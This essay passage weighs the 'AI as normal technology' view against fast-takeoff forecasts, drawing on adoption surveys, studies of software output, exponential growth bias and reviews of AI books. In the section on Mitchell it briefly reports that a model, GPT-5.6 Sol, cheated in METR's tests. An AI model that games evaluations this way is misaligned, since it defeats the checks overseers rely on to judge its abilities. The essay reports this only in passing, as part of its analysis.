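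The companies have made optimistic forecasts too. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government it expected systems matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical. A few months remain before the forecast's deadline, but in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI was mainly assisting people. OpenAI's goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though Sam Altman has said the company might completely fail to meet it.

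Kokotajlo and Erdil have also made testable predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

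## Why capable AI may still change the world slowly

Most forecasts for 2027 concern what AI systems will be able to do. Jobs, medicine and politics change only when people use those abilities, which can take much longer. An author who writes about AI's effects on society therefore has good reason to give capability trends limited weight.

The best-known case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who also wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*. They argue that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. They call AI "normal" because they think it is a tool people can keep control of, and that institutions will shape its effects as much as the technology does. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They present their view as the median outcome, without giving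 probabilities.

### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

The essay separates progress in AI methods from the applications people build with them and from the adoption of those applications. In a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan gave a four-stage version of this distinction, using software engineering as his example.

| Stage | In software engineering | What limits its speed |
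|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Models get better at writing code | Some lessons come only from real-world use |
| Products and applications | Developers build coding agents around the models | A capable model isn't yet a useful product |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn to work with agents | People need time to find out what works |
| Adaptation | Companies might write their own software instead of buying it | Organisations, training and laws have to change |

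Progress at one stage can take a long time to reach the next. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, gives the example of reasoning models, which hardly anyone was using nearly a year after their release. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing between models automatically for ChatGPT users.

The earlier stages also depend on the later ones, because developers learn from how people use their products. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which took about 20 years of development and painstaking field trials.

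Narayanan expects adaptation to be the slowest stage. When electricity arrived, factory owners tried to replace their steam engines with electric power without changing anything else, which didn't work. It took 40 years to develop factories that made use of the ability to send power anywhere, along with a new layout based on the assembly line, new ways of training and hiring workers, and new labour laws. He thinks adaptation to AI has not really started, even in software engineering.

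Suppose a technology needs one year of research, one year of product development and 20 years of adoption and adaptation. If AI made the research ten times as fast, the total would fall from 22 years to just over 21. In practice the stages overlap, but this is roughly why Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed recursive self-improvement in their essay. In the guide, they argue that the main bottlenecks lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

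Their forecast doesn't require AI progress to stall. They wrote that a disappointing new model shouldn't make anyone more sympathetic to their view, and that a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone less so. This protects the argument from most evidence about capabilities, but also means that such evidence can hardly test it.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2026

In the July keynote, Narayanan was more guarded about self-improvement. He said the framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity, possibly caused by recursive self-improvement, made AI's future effects very different from those of past technologies. He still thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. His caveat about a discontinuity matters more now because METR's report on Anthropic came out four months after the keynote.

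An August 2026 essay on two case studies, listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's index of essays, *At a glance*, concludes that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. That is compatible with METR's finding, since Anthropic's staff said AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people.

In Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan explains why people remain necessary. He divides cognitive work into three roughly equal parts, which are deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result, including checking it and being accountable for it. AI now writes most code, but the number of employed software engineers is still growing, and he finds that deciding and delivering have expanded to fill the time saved.

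If deciding, coding and checking each take a third of the time, even instant coding would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast. The speedup could be larger if AI also did some of the deciding and checking. Narayanan's argument that change will take decades therefore depends less on AI's present weaknesses than on whether organisations will keep requiring a person to answer for the work.

### How quickly firms are adopting AI

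The share of US firms that reported using AI on one Census Bureau survey question rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, according to August 2026 publications by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. If the share kept rising at that rate, half a percentage point a month, it would take nearly five more years to reach half of all firms.

Other surveys from around the start of 2026 also suggest slow change. According to The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*, 80% of firms in a National Bureau of Economic Research survey reported that AI had no impact on their productivity or employment. In a Gallup survey, 38% of employees said their workplace had integrated AI, essentially unchanged from three months earlier. Sam Altman called the spread of AI "surprisingly slow" given what was possible. In November, thezvi's *AI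 #193* quoted Dean Ball of OpenAI as saying that he still occasionally came across Fortune 100 companies that had not adopted any coding agents.

But the number of firms using AI doesn't show how much they use it. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year when it was written in 2026. At that rate revenue quadruples in eight months, whereas the Census share grew by about a fifth. The comparison is loose because the revenue also comes from consumers and other countries, but much of the growth probably comes from existing customers using AI more heavily.

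Some evidence suggests that these customers benefit. Mint's *Here's how long it will take for AI to reach its potential* reports that three-quarters of 801 executives in a Wharton business school study saw positive returns on their AI spending. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI adoption at Wharton, rejects the idea that companies are "stuck in pilot mode". But the same article finds no clear productivity surge across the economy so far.

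### From code to finished software

Software is a better test because AI has advanced furthest there and researchers can measure several stages of the work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026, using public records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. It matches each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

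The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three.

| What Demirer and colleagues measured | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
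| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work still needed to review the code and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so one is a poor substitute for the other. The harmonic mean, under which extra labour could at most double research output, has an elasticity of 0.5. At 0.25, with equal weights, unlimited code and the same human effort would raise the next stage's output by only 26%.

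New software also needs users. In three of the four large app marketplaces the economists examined, the number of new apps has increased since mid-2025; in the fourth, it has changed little. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data are consistent with either explanation.

The study is observational, and developers may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period, which would exaggerate its effect. Matching developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity reduces this problem, and the economists also ran the same analysis on coding tools that don't use AI. Releases are an imperfect measure of output, since one release may contain far more than another. The effect has also grown as tools have improved. Autocomplete alone raised releases by only 10%.

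Workers' own estimates show a similar gap. In METR's May 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?*, published in January 2026, describes a study that found a far smaller gain. The study trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code in 30 million commits. It estimated that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions in the United States but had raised quarterly output by only 3.6%.

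### Why slow adoption may not slow AI research

AI companies can use a new model and reorganise their work around it before anyone else sees it, so they don't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which ten million digital researchers improve algorithms in a data centre while daily life looks much as it did before. In that scenario, there are 300 million of them less than a year later, and they are smarter than people.

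This is a strong objection to using adoption surveys as evidence about the software loop. A bank that is slow to buy coding agents doesn't delay an experiment at Anthropic. Demirer and colleagues' results don't measure the loop directly either, because they leave out software that companies write for internal use. But the pattern they found may also exist inside AI companies. An eightfold increase in Anthropic's code has coincided with a rough doubling of its models' pace of improvement, and METR doesn't attribute all of that to AI.

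Slow adoption could still hold back AI research indirectly, because customers pay for the chips and developers learn from real-world use. A shortage of customers doesn't seem to be slowing research much yet, judging by Todd's revenue figures. The need for real-world experience might matter more, particularly for skills that a model can't practise in a data centre.

Some effects of AI don't depend on broad adoption. A hospital might take ten years to reorganise its work around AI, but an attacker could use a new model against the hospital's computers within a week. To deal with such threats, Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient than take drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence. But resilience takes time to build, so the speed of AI progress matters more for security than for the economic changes they expect.

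### Whether AI could do the work of adoption

80,000 Hours suggests that digital workers could drop into existing jobs and so spread much faster than earlier technologies. Narayanan replies that people also hoped electric power would be a drop-in replacement. But electricity couldn't redesign the factory, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system could study how a company works, connect its old databases, write the new procedures and train the staff.

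According to thezvi, Cisco plans to have two people use AI to rewrite 98% of its old code within two years, but the person in charge still has to show within four weeks that it can be done. In 2025, OpenAI was sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, which suggests that adoption still needed skilled people.

Other obstacles have little to do with what AI can do. The head of the freight company Flexport said that a large European logistics company blamed German workers' councils for its failure to use AI. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although its drawbacks are well known. AI could design a better system, but the authorities would still have to approve it.

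In the Persuasion interview, Yascha Mounk raised the possibility that new companies, built around AI from the start, might not need the human judgement that existing ones do. Competition from them would then change industries even if old companies were slow to adapt. This seems plausible within a few years in software, where almost anyone can start a company. It would probably take much longer in medicine or aviation, where a new company needs permission to operate.

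### Steady progress and thresholds of usefulness

Noah Smith doubts that the debate about an intelligence explosion matters as much as people think. He wrote on Noahpinion in November 2026 that, even at the current steady pace, AI will become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. In his introduction to Naam's September essay, he predicted that the AI of 2040 would look "godlike" whether or not an explosion came first. If he is right, rejecting the idea of an explosion doesn't by itself justify an author in ignoring rapid progress.

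Smith had also observed on Noahpinion, earlier in 2026, that people still lived basically the same lives despite AI's abilities. He explains this by arguing that technologies take effect only once they are useful enough to be worth the cost of adopting. They then raise productivity rapidly in one part of the economy, and the gain is complete fairly soon. He cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machines, and calls these bursts "little local Singularities".

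Suppose a task takes a person an hour, checking an AI system's attempt takes 20 minutes, and the person has to redo the whole task if the attempt failed. Using AI saves time on average only if it succeeds more than a third of the time. Raising the success rate from 10% to 30% would not make AI worth adopting, but raising it from 30% to 50% would. Steady progress could therefore have no visible effect for years and then transform a particular job quickly.

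Smith and Narayanan both use electrification as evidence, and their accounts are compatible. A factory could become more productive soon after its owner rebuilt it, even though decades passed before most owners did so. The overall pace would then depend on how many industries crossed their thresholds at about the same time. Smith is less convincing when he says it isn't obvious why an explosion would be more dangerous than today's rapid progress. If a decade of change arrived in one year, governments and companies would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new ability.

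### Where the predictions differ

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that the world of 2027 would look much like the world of 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. But both views predict that most people's lives will look fairly normal until an explosion is well under way. Slow adoption in 2026 is therefore poor evidence against an explosion, just as faster research at Anthropic doesn't do much to rule out slow diffusion. The views differ more clearly about what would happen once AI could do most of the research.

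| Question | AI as normal technology | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| What follows the automation of AI research? | No sudden loss of most jobs | AI rapidly takes on chip production, robotics, science and then the wider economy |
| How long does economic transformation take? | Decades | A few years |
| Do people keep deciding on and checking the work? | Yes, and this becomes more of their job | Less and less, as AI learns to do it |
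| Can AI far outperform trained teams at forecasting elections? | No | Probably, since human ability is no natural limit |

Some positions fall in between, although Narayanan and Kapoor think it is hard to find a consistent one. 80,000 Hours describes a slower takeoff, driven mainly by chips and robots, in which change accelerates over 5 to 20 years. Some critics of Narayanan and Kapoor also accept much of their forecast about jobs. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong that the labour market will still be recognisable in 2035, but sees a more important question in whether AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

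Software will probably provide the earliest test. If human review and accountability are lasting limits, releases and use should continue to lag far behind the amount of code written as models improve. If AI can take over those stages too, releases should start to catch up, and each release should need fewer people.

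## What it means to underweight the pace, and why an author might

An author who expects people to adopt AI slowly can reasonably write little about how fast it improves. Another might write just as little because it never occurred to them that AI could speed up AI research. Critics who say books underrate the pace of progress need to separate these cases, because only the first omission is based on an argument.

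### Four versions of the charge

| What the author has done | How a reader can tell | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Used facts that have gone stale | The models and scores in the book are no longer the best | Age, which matters only if the conclusions depend on those facts |
| Assumed that progress stays at a constant rate or stops | The forecasts need the assumption, but the author doesn't defend it | An unsupported premise |
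| Never mentioned that AI could speed up AI research | The idea is missing even from chapters on AI's future | Neglect, if the subject depends on AI's future pace |
| Considered the idea and rejected it | The author gives reasons | Disagreement |

Outdated facts often don't weaken a book's argument. If an author calls GPT-4 the best model, an argument about who is liable for a chatbot's mistakes will still work. But if the author concludes that a job is safe because GPT-4 can't do it, that conclusion may not hold for later models.

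An author who assumes a constant rate of progress can still expect large changes, and that assumption fitted the public measures fairly well from 2024 to September 2026. Assuming that progress will stop needs much stronger justification.

Failing to discuss the pace of AI progress is a flaw only in a book whose subject depends on it. A guide to using chatbots in next term's lessons doesn't need to discuss intelligence explosions, but a book about which careers will be safe in 2045 does.

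An author who gives reasons for rejecting the idea of rapid acceleration may be wrong, but readers can judge those reasons. Wood (2025), in *The most dangerous book about AI ever written*, calls Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* "stuck in the past". By Wood's account, though, Becker argues that superintelligence would require understanding and copying the human brain, and that exponential trends such as Moore's law slow down or stop. Wood replies that developers built today's models without understanding the brain, and that the shape of the curve matters less than whether AI can improve the design of later AI. If Wood is right, Becker argued badly but did not ignore the subject.

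An author's reasons for doubting rapid acceleration can fail to address the argument for it. For example, the end of Moore's law doesn't refute a feedback loop driven by better software. So it is fair to ask whether an author answered the argument as its best advocates were making it at the time.

Some critics accept that they are dealing with disagreement. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, calls its biggest dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". It expects AI to begin recursively improving itself within two to ten years, after which arguments about what AI can't do would no longer apply. It also disputes six specific theses, including the claim that AI progress has strict "speed limits".

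### Who makes the charge

Bayesian Investor's *Uncontrollable* (2025), a blogger's review of Darren McKee's book of the same name, comes closest to charging AI books in general with underweighting the pace. It claims that "most AI books say something that gets discredited" within about 14 months. The complaint is about stale facts, not about ignoring acceleration, and the blogger gives no count.

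The same blogger objects that Mustafa Suleyman recommends avoiding recursive self-improvement in *The Coming Wave* (2023) but "devotes just one sentence to that". The blogger expects AI to surpass people in the early 2030s, and writes that even *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn of human extinction, "isn't forceful enough about the 'soon' part". This second criticism is about timelines, not takeoff speed.

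The Economist's *The five best books to understand AI* says that AI academics explain the technology well but are "less robust at foreseeing the implications", and it mostly recommends books by outsiders.

Other reviewers complain of the opposite. In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a Physics Today reviewer wishes that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had asked whether superintelligence deserves so much attention when existing AI already causes problems. In *More Was Possible*, Collier complains that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on premises they don't fully explain.

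Nobody appears to have counted how many books fail in any of the four ways, so the claim that "many" do is unproven. It would be fairly easy to draw a random sample of books on AI's future and have two readers independently classify each one using the table above. If 30 of 50 sampled books never mentioned that AI could speed up AI research, the true share would probably lie between 46% and 74%, which would justify "many" but not quite "most".

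### How much weight is enough

A critic who says an author gives a possibility too little weight needs some idea of the right weight, and informed people differ widely about that. Erdil puts the chance of a software explosion within three years at 10% to 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. An author who puts it at 10% agrees with Erdil, and a critic would have to show that the evidence supports Kokotajlo's estimate to call that a mistake.

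A near-zero probability of superintelligence in 2027 is much harder to defend. Zvi wrote in November 2026 that anyone who doesn't give it "an importantly non-zero chance" is making a clear mistake. He thinks it is equally wrong to treat it as the baseline, and says plans should also work if superintelligence takes longer.

Even an unlikely outcome can deserve space in a book if it would overturn the book's conclusions. Suppose an author predicts that most office jobs will survive until 2045, but sees a 10% chance that AI will take them over by 2032. Explaining this would take only a paragraph and might change how a reader chooses a career.

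Critics also have to judge a book by the evidence available when its author finished it. The idea of an intelligence explosion dates from the 1960s, but the measurements are new. In early 2025, an author could fairly write that nobody had shown AI to be speeding up its own development. An author making the same claim in December 2026 would have to address METR's report on Anthropic.

Older books deserve even more allowance. Scientific American's *Our Final Invention*, a review of James Barrat's 2013 book, says that artificial general intelligence was then "essentially never in the news" and that most AI researchers weren't worried. An author who gave the subject a few pages at that time paid it more attention than most of the field did.

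The standard for promptness shouldn't be too strict either. If people who publish new forecasts every few months were late to update, as Zvi complains, authors who can revise only in a new edition will usually update even later.

### Publishing delay

An author has to finish a book months before anyone can buy it. The effect depends on how fast the subject moves:

| Doubling time of METR's time horizons | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 18 months |
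|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 3.6-fold | 7-fold |
| Four months (trend since 2023) | 8-fold | 23-fold |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 17-fold | 71-fold |

The delays in the table are illustrations, since schedules vary. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to finish their book on AI as normal technology in late 2026 and publish it in 2027. *Help me launch Obsolete* asks readers to preorder a book that is already written. Delays can also date books by authors who believe in acceleration. The Spectator's *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds* (2024) blames publishing timetables for the "almost quaint" feel of some of Kurzweil's remarks on language models in *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

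Delay makes a description of AI's current abilities go out of date much faster than a description of how quickly they are improving. An author who wrote in November 2025 that the best model had a time horizon of about five hours would have been out of date within three months. Adding that the horizon was doubling roughly every four months would have let readers update the figure themselves. Bayesian Investor wanted Suleyman to do something similar by including a graph of the increasing generality of AI systems, although the numbers would have been somewhat arbitrary.

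Books don't always go out of date quickly, since the same reviewer found nothing clearly out of date in McKee's book after 14 months. Delay also can't explain why an author would leave out a sixty-year-old idea.

### Exponential growth bias

People tend to underestimate exponential growth even when they can see the numbers. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue a series that grew about 2.7-fold a year. The correct answer for the tenth year was about 22,000. In one of their experiments, 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it (Teichman and Zamir, 2022).

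A simple formula describes the error. If the true series is y = e^(bx), people continue it as though it were

y = α·e^(βbx)

where α is about 1 and β is usually below 0.2. In other words, they take in less than a fifth of the real growth rate. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summarise this result, and found that showing people more of the series didn't help. If an author made the same error about time horizons, with β at 0.2 and a doubling time of four months, 18 months of growth would look like a 1.9-fold rise instead of a 23-fold one.

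The way exponential change is presented affects how badly people misjudge it. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people did much better with shrinking series, though even then only about a quarter gave correct answers in the numerical version. In an experiment on infectious disease described in *Intuition and exponential growth*, 90% of participants showed the bias when they were told that cases grew by 26% a day, and the median answer was 15,000 when the truth was about a million. When they were told instead that cases doubled every three days, which is nearly the same rate, 67% showed the bias and the median was 256,000. Researchers usually quote METR's trend as a doubling time, so an author is likely to see it in the less misleading form.

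In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people underestimated future growth when the chart used a linear scale but overestimated it when the chart used a logarithmic scale, which AI forecasters often use.

Some training helps people estimate exponential growth. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans in March 2020 to recall case numbers for the previous five days. Participants guessed too high for the early days and too low for the later ones, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. In another experiment, some participants predicted the next 15 days in three-day steps, the time cases took to double. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who estimated the final number directly. An author could help readers in the same way by writing out a year of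 doublings, from 5 hours to 10, then 20, then 40.

Expertise also reduces the error. According to Econlib (2009), about nine in ten participants guessed too low on a question about economic growth, but experts' guesses were closer.

Recent AI progress shows how far off a straight-line forecast can be. The best time horizon rose from 60 minutes in February 2025 to 320 in November. Adding the same number of minutes each month would have given about 11 hours by November 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

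This makes the bias a plausible reason for authors to underrate fast progress. But none of these experiments tested people who write about AI. Guessing low can also be sensible, because many real growth curves level off. An epidemic, for instance, slows as fewer people are left to infect. The experiments also concern growth at a constant percentage rate, which isn't acceleration. An author could understand exponential growth and still not consider that AI might shorten the doubling time.

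### Hidden models and distrust of companies

Authors can't report what companies don't show them. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had what its *Progress Report* (2026) calls unprecedented access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. An author working from public sources in October 2026 would have seen roughly steady progress while METR was finding that Anthropic's pace had probably doubled.

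An author who declines to take AI companies' conclusions on trust is being careful, because companies publish some of them without the underlying data. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on internal tests of AI research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

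Authors may also distrust the companies' motives, because talk of extremely powerful AI attracts investors and can distract from the harm existing products do. Bayesian Investor asks whether AI companies have grown confident about superintelligence because they know more than other experts or because they attract optimists. Wood thinks careless enthusiasts also drive critics away, because critics notice exaggerated or overly precise claims about the singularity and conclude that the entire subject is like that.

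A source's bias can be a reason to give its claim almost no weight, but not to think the claim less likely than before. Suppose an author thinks there is a 20% chance that AI research is accelerating, and a company then announces that it is. If the company would have made the announcement whether or not it was true, the author should stay at 20%. If it would do so 90% of the time when true and 60% when false, the author should move up to 27%.

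But distrust can become a reason for disbelief. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, by a longtime Doctorow fan, challenges the cynicism about the AI safety movement in Cory Doctorow's *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (June 2026). It also disputes the claim that AI risk is invented. Commercial hype is a poor explanation for warnings from academics such as Hinton and Bengio. It doesn't fit all of the companies' own statements either, since METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 understated the company's acceleration.

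Some authors may expect faster progress than they admit in print. The blogger Bayesian Investor found the overall tone of *The Coming Wave* calmer than its most alarming passages, and wondered whether Suleyman expected readers to reject a more frightened tone. In 2022 the blogger had tried to persuade superforecasters that AI would transform the world within a decade or so, but mostly failed because they wanted stronger proof for such an unusual claim. An author who plays down the pace to keep readers may still leave them with the wrong impression.

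### What failed predictions justify

The best reason for caution is that confident people have been wrong about this before. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. In 1958 he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. Of the dates that Good and Vinge gave, only Vinge's outer limit of 2030 is still ahead.

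Kurzweil's record is mixed, and assessments of it differ. He judged 86% of his predictions for 2009 to be correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong put the share below half, and they rated his predictions for 2019 as even less accurate.

Kurzweil's predictions about hardware are easier to check. The Spectator reports that a dollar bought about 12 million computations per second in 2005 and about 48 billion in 2024. That is a 4,000-fold improvement, or a doubling every 19 months. In 2001, Kurzweil had put the doubling time at one year and expected it to keep shrinking. Even a constant one-year doubling time would have produced a 500,000-fold improvement. If the figures are comparable, he correctly predicted that computing would become far cheaper, but the trend did not accelerate as he expected.

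His best-known forecast, human-level AI by 2029, is still open. It seemed wildly optimistic to most people in 2005, but by July 2026 it fell between the dates Metaculus forecast for its two versions of general AI.

This record justifies putting wide ranges around any date and distrusting anyone who names a single year. Simon had seen programs prove theorems and solve puzzles, and he mistakenly expected the rest of human work to follow soon. Anyone who now generalizes from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, to all other work risks a similar mistake.

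The record doesn't show that the event will never happen. If AI surpasses people in 2040, every prediction of an earlier date will have failed, just as it would if AI never did. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much the failures should count. After n years without an event, the rule puts the chance of it happening in the next m years at:

m / (n + m + 1)

Sixty years after Good's paper, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/71, or about 14%. The rule's estimate starts too high, because it gives even odds of success in the first year. But if we correct for this by adding a hundred years of failure at the start, the chance is still about 6%.

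These figures reflect only the passage of time. In 1965, machines weren't doing AI research, so Simon couldn't measure whether they were speeding it up. An author writing today can look at how much of the research AI does and whether models are improving faster as a result, and so has less excuse for relying only on the old failures.

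## How particular books treat the pace of AI

The eight books here all came out before METR's report of November 2026, so they can't fairly be faulted for omitting it. Five are sceptical about rapid progress or superintelligence: Melanie Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI Snake Oil*, Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's *The AI Con*, and Cory Doctorow's *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. The other three, by Ray Kurzweil, by James Barrat, and by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, are about superintelligence, which their authors expect to come.

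An author may rely on outdated facts, assume that progress will stay steady or stop, never mention that AI could speed up AI research, or consider that idea and reject it. Enthusiasts who assume acceleration should have to defend that premise, just as authors who assume steady progress should.

### Mitchell and common sense

Mitchell, a computer scientist, published *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* in 2019. According to a review in Communications of the ACM, she accepted that machines could in principle become more intelligent than people, but thought this was at least several decades away. Her main reason was that superintelligence would require common sense, which she thought machines were nowhere near acquiring.

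She also presents the other side. Warne (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, summarises her account of the argument that increasingly powerful computers will soon recreate human-level intelligence, along with the objection that hardware has shown exponential growth more than software has. That objection was reasonable in 2019 but is weaker now. By the GPT-2 measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, software efficiency has since doubled about every nine months, whereas chip density has historically doubled about every two years.

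The point about common sense is harder to judge. GPT-6 Astra's 63% on ARC-AGI-3 shows some kind of progress, but the test's unfamiliar environments are much simpler than everyday life. In an El País interview (*Melanie Mitchell*, 2024), Mitchell still considered superintelligence very far off and expected the next big leap to come from robots that experience the world as a child does. If she is right, AI will be slow to match people's general abilities. That matters less for the feedback loop, because a system can write and test AI code without a child's experience of the physical world.

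Her timing has not been proved wrong either. "Several decades" after 2019 is close to 2050, the median date experts gave the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026.

Other books from those years contain bolder claims. The same reviewer recalls that Toby Walsh, in *Android Dreams*, thought it would take significant human effort to get the Go program AlphaGo to play even chess well. A year later, AlphaZero mastered chess using the same principles and no human games. Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, by contrast, gave the reviewer the impression that superintelligence was imminent, and it hasn't arrived.

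Mitchell was right that AI systems can appear to do a task when they have only found a shortcut, and this problem has outlasted the systems she described. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature* retells her story of a student whose network seemed to recognise photographs of animals but had learned to look for blurry backgrounds, which are common in nature photographs. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests was a more sophisticated version of the same problem. Her worry that people trust flawed and biased systems too much doesn't depend on the pace of progress either.

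### *AI Snake Oil* and the ladder of generality

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI Snake Oil* (2024) devotes a chapter to whether advanced AI threatens humanity. The book defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do most economically relevant tasks as effectively as any human. It describes progress towards AGI as a ladder, where each rung is a more flexible and general way of computing than the one below, and no single invention suddenly makes a machine general. Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* calls Narayanan and Kapoor's outlook the Princeton School and says that this school considers a fast takeoff very unlikely.

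The ladder is a good argument against the idea that one clever program could become all-powerful overnight, but it doesn't show how quickly researchers will climb. Reasoning models could count as one rung, which people reached with little help from AI. If AI systems do more of the research needed for the next rung, people could reach it sooner, and the one after that sooner still. The argument for acceleration is compatible with the ladder because it depends on many improvements in succession rather than a single leap.

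The pair also argue that AGI would be a threat only if it worked reliably. Reliability matters for automated research too, since small chances of failure add up over a day's work. But AI research has many easy-to-run tests that catch mistakes, so a system could be useful there even if it were too unreliable to run a power station.

In September 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor were already confident that AI posed no existential risk, as they explained in Semafor's *The Princeton researchers calling out AI snake oil*. They later developed their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, and in June 2026 they still described their newsletter as being about AI as a "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". In the book, they disagree with the case for fast takeoff, but in July 2026 Narayanan allowed that recursive self-improvement might create a discontinuity to which their framework would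 not apply.

Much of the book instead separates products that work from products that can't do what the seller claims, such as many tools for predicting what a person will do. The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point* lists systems that companies and governments call AI, including software that wrongly flags migrants for welfare fraud and software that is supposed to predict crime but only sends police to nonwhite neighbourhoods. Better language models won't make such software fair or accurate.

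The book's security advice would also be at least as useful if AI improved faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, although governments would have less time to follow it. They want governments to regulate laboratories that synthesise viruses and to require power plants to keep their controls off the internet, whatever AI models can do.

### Becker's case against the singularity

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the second chapter of *More Everything Forever*, Becker (2025) replies in detail to the idea of runaway progress. He first explains the feedback loop fairly. If people took 30 years to build the first AGI and would need 60 more to build a better one, the first AGI might do that work in a year or even a few days, and each successor would be faster still. Becker then gives several reasons for thinking that this won't happen.

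One of Becker's arguments is that exponential growth always ends. The top speed of human travel rose from that of a galloping horse to 24,816 miles per hour in May 1969, when Apollo 10 returned from the Moon, and no one had gone faster by the time Becker wrote. His best example concerns singular growth, which is fast enough to reach infinity in a finite time. In 1960, researchers at the University of Illinois noticed that the world's population had grown faster than exponentially for two thousand years, and calculated that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026 if the trend continued. They were joking. The growth rate peaked three years later at 2.2% a year, and the population on that date in 2026 was a little over eight billion.

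The population trend shows how badly a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date can fail, though few people who use such curves for AI expect literal infinity. It also shows how long such a curve can hold. Someone who dismissed the trend in the year 1000 because growth must end some day would have been right about that but missed nearly all of the growth.

Becker's second reason is that ideas get harder to find. He cites Bloom and colleagues on the rising research effort behind Moore's law. On its own, this example supports the opposing view, because the returns to research (r) for chips were nearly 5.

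Another figure he takes from the same study supports him much better. To keep GDP per person growing steadily, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years. If GDP per person grows by 2% a year, it doubles in about 35 years, during which research effort doubles about 2.7 times. That makes r about 0.37. If AI software had returns that low, each doubling would take about three times as long as the one before, even with AI doing all the research, so an explosion would fade almost at once.

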